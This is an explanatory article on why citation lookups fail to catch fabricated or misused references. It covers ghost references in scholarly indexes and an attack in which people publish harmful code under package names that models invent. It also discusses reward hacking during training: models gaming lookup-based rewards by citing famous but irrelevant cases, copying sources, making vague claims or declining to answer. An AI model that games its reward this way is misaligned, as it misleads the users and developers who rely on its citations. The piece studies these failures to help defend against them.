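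According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries for references they can't match, so a ghost reference gets no record of its own there, however many papers cite it. The commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science let users search unmatched references, but only through separate features that few people know about.

A ghost reference can still do harm in these indexes if their software matches it to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gains a false citation, and a checker may accept the ghost as a slightly garbled reference to it. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a rule that could produce such a match. It accepts two titles as the same if the longer one begins or ends with the shorter one and the shorter has at least ten letters or digits. This is useful when an author has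 left out a subtitle, but it would also match an invented paper called "Sleep and memory in older adults: a trial of melatonin" to a real one called "Sleep and memory in older adults".

Limiting an index to matched works also doesn't guarantee their quality. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* describes a search for papers containing either of two phrases typical of ChatGPT, one of which was "as of my last knowledge update". The researchers found 139 papers whose authors appeared to have used a chatbot without saying so. Google Scholar listed them as ordinary results, and 19 were in journals that established indexes cover. These papers exist, so they correctly pass an existence check, even though much of their content may be made up. The search could not find papers whose authors had removed the phrases.

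### The growth of citation-only entries

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured how often references match only other people's references. The researchers call these citation-only entries. Neither their index nor Google Scholar had a record of the work itself, but Google Scholar had either a "[CITATION]" entry or another paper that mentioned the exact title. On arXiv, the share of citation-only references has risen steeply since 2024. The supplement by Zhao and colleagues shows similar increases for bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central from the middle of that year.

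Some citation-only entries are real works that no index holds, rather than ghosts. But authors in so many fields had no obvious reason to start citing more obscure works in the same year, and the rise in citation-only entries coincides with the rise in unmatched references. The researchers warn that the build-up of such entries "may begin to erode the mechanisms we have to detect them".

The researchers' own method is vulnerable to this because its last step accepts any title that has three citations or appears in three records. They set the threshold at three because a fabricated reference can appear in Google Scholar after a single paper cites it. The threshold screens out a reference that only one paper has cited, but the same reference can pass once two other papers have copied it. Tay's ghost reference, which has 43 citations, would pass.

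This weakness could eventually make the problem appear to shrink when it hasn't. If authors cite 1,000 different ghost references each year, and 50 of them have three citations when the researchers check, the method can detect at most 950. If copying raises the 50 to 300 a few years later while the total stays at 1,000, it can detect at most 700, an apparent fall of 26%. There is no sign that this has distorted the published trend so far. The researchers got similar results with a limit of two citations, and the bias would make their estimate too low.

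### The effect on a successful lookup

Contamination raises the false-match rate, f. With p for the share of fabricated citations and c for coverage, as in the formula for empty results, the probability that a citation is fabricated even though the lookup found it is:

P(fabricated | found) = pf / [pf + (1 − p)c]

The table uses invented figures. Of 10,000 citations, 2,000 are fabricated, and the source holds 95% of the real works, so a lookup finds 7,600 of the 8,000 real citations.

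| False-match rate | Fabricated citations found | Share of found citations that are fabricated | Share of empty results that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.3% | 83% |
| 10% | 200 | 2.6% | 82% |
| 30% | 600 | 7.3% | 78% |

As the false-match rate rises from 1% to 30%, a successful lookup becomes almost 30 times as likely to be wrong, while an empty result stays about as reliable as before. An institution that judges its checks by how many of their alarms are correct could miss this deterioration, because the additional errors are all among the citations that passed.

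The damage also depends on how common fabrication is. If only 2% of the citations are fabricated, they make up only about 0.6% of those found, even with a false-match rate of 30%.

A tester who looks up 100 newly invented titles will probably find almost none, because nobody has cited them yet, and so underestimate the false-match rate. The test needs ghost references that models and authors have already put into circulation, which are also the ones a checker is most likely to meet.

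### Software packages with invented names

Ghost references mostly accumulate through carelessness, but someone can also add a record on purpose. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code downloaded by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes call for packages that don't exist. Installing such a package normally fails, which reveals the error. But most registries let anyone publish a package under an unused name, so someone who notices that models tend to invent a particular name can publish harmful code under it. The installation then succeeds, so it no longer reveals the error, and it puts the harmful code on the programmer's computer.

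Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers ran a sample of the prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came up every time, and this repetition makes this kind of attack practical. The models are now old, and newer ones may invent fewer names.

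The registries mostly respond after someone has reported a harmful package. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspect project so that people can't easily install it. The npm registry replaces some removed packages with an empty placeholder so that no one else can take the name, but neither measure stops someone from registering a harmful package in the first place.

A registry entry is a constitutive record, so the lookup is never wrong about whether the package exists. But the programmer needs to know whether this is the package that other developers know and trust, and the lookup doesn't show that. Some evidence comes from checking who published it, how long it has existed and whether an established project's own documentation refers to it. Download counts are weaker evidence, since everyone who follows the same mistaken advice adds to them.

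### Quarantine, labels and independent sources

The people who run a source can isolate suspect material, as Lexis does when it blocks links from invented citations and PyPI does with suspect packages. But someone has to suspect the material first, and isolating it doesn't remove copies elsewhere. A study of chatbot-written papers found the 20 on health at 46 web addresses, so a journal that retracted one would often leave other copies online.

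Another defence is to label each record with its origin. Google Scholar's "[CITATION]" mark does this, but it helps only readers who know what it means, and it can disappear when another system copies the details. A label can also be inaccurate. Westlaw's note that invented citations are not attributable to the court is correct for Castel's order but would be false for Wingate's, where the court itself cited *Cousins*. When UNC Law Library described the new Lexis notice, researchers could not yet search for its text to find the affected decisions.

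Checking an independent source avoids both problems, provided that it didn't get its record from the same place. For a journal article, a checker can look at the journal's own contents page for the cited volume, which the publisher compiles from the articles it printed. Another paper's bibliography would not be independent. For a case in a printed reporter, anyone can consult free collections such as the Caselaw Access Project, but this doesn't work for cases cited only by a Westlaw number. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a reader without a subscription who finds an invented reporter citation in a filing has reason to suspect its Westlaw numbers too, but can't tell which are false.

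Most chatbot-written papers that appeared in journals would pass even a check against the journal's own contents page, because the journal did publish them. To find out whether such a paper reports real research, someone has to read it and ask to see the data.

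## What happens when a model is built or trained to pass the lookup?

A developer can build a model so that its citations always pass a lookup, or reward it during training whenever they do. Either choice changes what a pass means, because the lookup has then influenced how the model writes. Without that influence, someone who looks up the citations in a finished answer learns something about that answer.

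A lookup lets more errors through when a program uses it to choose between drafts. Suppose no case supports the point a user wants to make, but each draft has a 10% chance of passing anyway, for instance by citing a real but irrelevant case. If the program tries up to 20 drafts against the same database and matching rule, the chance that one of them passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program gives each a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality the designers wanted falls.

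### Citing by identifier

Tay describes a four-step design for academic search tools that prevents a model from inventing references by not letting it write them.

1. The database gives every passage an identifier, and a search returns passages with their identifiers attached.
2. The model writes an answer from these passages and cites them only by identifier, as in "Night shifts shorten sleep [P-4071]".
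3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, confirms that each identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and exists in the database.
4. Another such program replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

The model never writes an author, title or year, so it can't invent one, and step 3 catches any identifier it makes up. Every reference the reader sees therefore has a record in the database, although any mistake in that record will appear too. But the program doesn't read the sentence, so P-4071 would pass just as easily after "Night shifts lengthen sleep". The design also needs a known, limited collection of documents, and Tay notes that a chatbot searching the open web can't easily adopt it.

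Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *ATTRICITE* how much can still go wrong when every citation is real. They gave language models passages from computer science papers with one citation removed. Each model searched Semantic Scholar and had to choose the missing paper from the results, so it couldn't name a paper that had no record there. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the paper the author had cited for 49.4% of 299 test passages. Choi and colleagues then trained it on 350 other passages, with a reward of 1 for choosing the cited paper and 0 for anything else, and its score rose to 59.8%. Some of the other choices may also have been good citations, since several papers can support the same sentence. A match shows only that the model agreed with the author, who may have cited the wrong paper.

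GopherCite, an early system described by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), applied the same kind of guarantee to quotations. It backed each answer with a quotation from a web page, and software could restrict its output so that every quotation matched the page word for word. When the model had this restriction but no special training, human raters found only 20.7% of its answers to a set of explanatory questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. The best version reached 66.9% after training on raters' judgements, with a second model picking the best of 16 drafts. Because the restriction already guaranteed an exact match, the improvement had to come from the judgements about support.

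### A reward for citations that resolve

In an invented example, a developer gives a legal model 1 point when a lookup finds its citation and 0 points otherwise. The model can search for an authority that fits its argument, which succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise produces no citation that the lookup can find. Or it can cite a famous real case, which the lookup always finds but which fits the argument only 10% of the time.

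| Way of answering | Citation resolves | Citation supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a fitting authority | 60% | 60% |
| Cite a famous case | 100% | 10% |

Searching earns 0.6 points on average and the famous case earns 1, so training favours the famous case. If the model cites it in a share q of its answers, then:

average reward = 0.6 + 0.4q

share of answers with support = 0.6 − 0.5q

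As training raises q from 0 to 1, the reward goes up from 0.6 to 1 and support falls from 60% to 10%. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model was improving.

Rewarding support as well as existence can make searching the better strategy. If support makes up a share w of the reward and existence the rest, searching still earns 0.6 and citing the famous case earns 1 − 0.9w, so searching earns more once w exceeds about 44%. The judge of support will make mistakes. If it accepts 16% of unsupported citations, about the rate at which GPT-5 missed misrepresented holdings in the test by Liu and colleagues, w has to exceed about 53%.

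Some recent training methods combine several measures. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, weights the quality of the cited content, as judged by a language model, at 0.6 and the structure of the citations at 0.4. An answer with perfect structure and no support would therefore still score 0.4.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write peer reviews and replies to them. An agent earns 1 point if the citations in its text exactly match its reference list and loses 1 point otherwise. An invented reference could pass this check by appearing in both places, so the reward also includes a term for agreement with outside sources. To discourage padding, the reward penalises an agent that cites each source more than 3.5 times on average, and it typically limits the list to two to five references.

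These limits are a precaution, not evidence that models trained on lookups fill their answers with real but irrelevant sources. The case for expecting this still rests mainly on reasoning like the example above.

A model can also pass a support check by copying. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) mention in *DR Tulu* that agents might copy retrieved text word for word to make sure their citations count as support. They trained a research agent with several rewards, including one for citations that support relevant claims. During training, a language model compared the agent's answers and wrote new scoring rules, some to penalise tricks such as copying. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, the agent scored 72.3 before reinforcement learning and 88.3 after. The improvement reflects the whole method, so it's unclear how much the citation reward contributed.

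### True statements that nobody asked for

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that models choose claims because a source covers them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards based on VeriScore's checks against the web. Their basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of checkable claims and F is the number of those with support. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

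| What the reward counted | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share of claims with support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The share, plus the number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| The share, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the basic reward, the answers became much more accurate by VeriScore's measure, but the judge rated them lower. Chen and colleagues found that some of the facts had little to do with the question, and adding a reward for the number of supported claims made this worse. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It described him as an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

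The relevance reward added a bonus when a language model acting as judge preferred the new answer to one from a reference model. Accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower than with the basic reward, and the judge now preferred the trained model's answers more than half the time.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained five methods for improving factuality, including Chen's, none of the published results held up in full. On a common benchmark, none of the five significantly beat the untrained model overall, although two did on long answers. Chen's method got only a tenth of its original training, so the result doesn't show that the full version fails. But they saw the same side effect, with 36% of its biographies containing supported but irrelevant claims. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy of every method that wrote long answers by 4 to 15 points.

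### Errors in the source and vaguer claims

Rewarding a model for agreeing with a source also rewards it for repeating the source's mistakes. GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, even though raters often found its answers supported. Menick and colleagues explain that their definition of "supported" doesn't separate what a document says from what is true, for example when the document describes a fictional world. Researchers have therefore observed that training for support can leave such errors in place. It may plausibly make a model repeat more of them, but so far this has only been argued. Similarly, if an index lists a ghost reference, a reward based on that index would encourage the model to cite it, but nobody seems to have measured whether models learn to do so.

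A model might also respond by becoming vague, though this too has only been argued, not shown. Suppose an answer contains ten checkable claims and six are supported. Under the basic reward used by Chen and colleagues, it gets 6/11, or about 0.55. If the model replaces the four unsupported claims with remarks such as "she was widely admired", which VeriScore should ignore because nobody can check them, the reward rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, although the reader gets no new facts. A model could also write that someone died "in the nineteenth century" instead of giving a year it might get wrong.

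*InFact* (2025) trains models to be informative as well as correct, which would counter this problem. But the remedy doesn't show how often lookup rewards cause it.

### Training on altered Ukrainian citations

Ovcharov, whose work on Ukrainian law showed how much a hallucination rate depends on the database, also used his citation data for training. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, he generated training examples automatically to avoid paying lawyers to label them. He used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts with the better one marked.

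He made a pair of texts from each of 2,244 court decisions from 2024. Both texts came from the same template and differed in only one citation. The better text kept a citation from the decision. In the worse one, a program replaced it with another article of the same legal code, an article number in a different code, or a number between 9000 and 9999, where no Ukrainian code has articles. He trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,795 of the pairs, repeating the training three times.

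The first version of the paper reported that a larger model ranked the text with the original citation above the altered one in 98.5% of pairs. Ovcharov has since withdrawn that figure because no run with the reported settings exists. The runs he has records for averaged 99.7% on 224 pairs kept out of training.

A model can do well on this test without knowing any law. In about a quarter of the pairs, the wrong article number is impossibly high. In about half, the program put the article in an unrelated code, which often clashes with the surrounding text. Accuracy passed 95% after only 30 of the 339 training steps, which is consistent with an easy task. Ovcharov warns that the result is no evidence that the model learned which statute governs a dispute. The result also doesn't show that the model invents fewer citations when it writes freely.

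### What to combine with a lookup reward

Lookup rewards still have advantages. A query takes little computation, gives the same result each time if the database hasn't changed, and isn't swayed by a confident tone or scholarly style. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes far more computation. Chen and colleagues used 32 powerful graphics processors just to extract and check claims during training, in addition to those that trained the model.

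A judge who doesn't look up citations is more easily swayed by them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a scoring model only on visible features of citations, without telling it whether the cited works existed. 86% of the time, it preferred answers from models with further training, such as chatbots receive, to answers from the raw models they started from, mainly because the further-trained models cited more. When the further-trained models were asked for citations, the estimated share of their answers with a fabricated or misgrounded citation also rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Raw models rarely cited anything, and in the original twelve-model set, their share fell from 9.0% to 0.8% when they were asked for citations.

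These results fit the idea that training rewards the appearance of evidence, but Naboulsi never varied the reward, and the results could also come from models simply following the request. A reward that includes a lookup would at least give no credit for a citation that isn't in the database, however convincing it looks.

To find out whether such a reward is causing harm, a developer can regularly take a sample of citations and check whether the sources support the claims, using people or a judge that plays no part in the reward. Even a small sample can reveal a collapse like the one in the legal example. The chance of finding five or fewer supported citations among 20 is about 0.2% if the overall support rate is 60%, and about 99% if it is 10%. Reliably detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 55%, takes about 1,500 citations from before the change and 1,500 from after it.

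A developer should also keep some sources out of training and use them for testing. If a model has learned to favour whatever the training database covers, its score should fall when the test uses a different source. Ovcharov's *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes an overlap that arose in testing rather than training. LEX Chat, a legal assistant, searched the same register of court decisions that the test database was drawn from. It beat the four other systems when he used the small version of the database, but its lead almost disappeared with the larger one. He excluded LEX Chat from his main comparison because the test couldn't separate accurate citation from overlap with the database.

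Choi and colleagues excluded every paper that was a correct answer in their test from the pool they used for training examples. Chen and colleagues used different models to judge the final answers than to judge answers during training. This guards against a model that has learned the quirks of one judge, but training and final judging both relied on web searches, so it is a weaker test of dependence on the source.

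Finally, the reward must penalize leaving out things the reader needs. Under Ovcharov's definition, an answer with no citations gets a perfect score, although he left such answers out of his averages. A model trained on that score could maximize it by never citing anything. Selecting for accuracy can have a similar effect. In an early training stage, Chen and colleagues kept only the most accurate of ten drafts for each question and trained the model on those. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

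*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counts how many of the necessary pieces of evidence an answer's citations cover, and separately rates how redundant or irrelevant the citations are. This scoring penalises missing evidence without rewarding unnecessary citations.

The size of the penalty matters too. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so by this part of the reward alone, it should answer only if p is above two-thirds. The published version of the trained model declined most questions on a test of short factual answers, and its score went up partly because the scoring ignored refusals.

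If declining scored 0, answering would give a higher expected score whenever p was above one-third. If declining lost 1 point, the same as a wrong answer, guessing would give a higher expected score whenever the model had any chance of being right.
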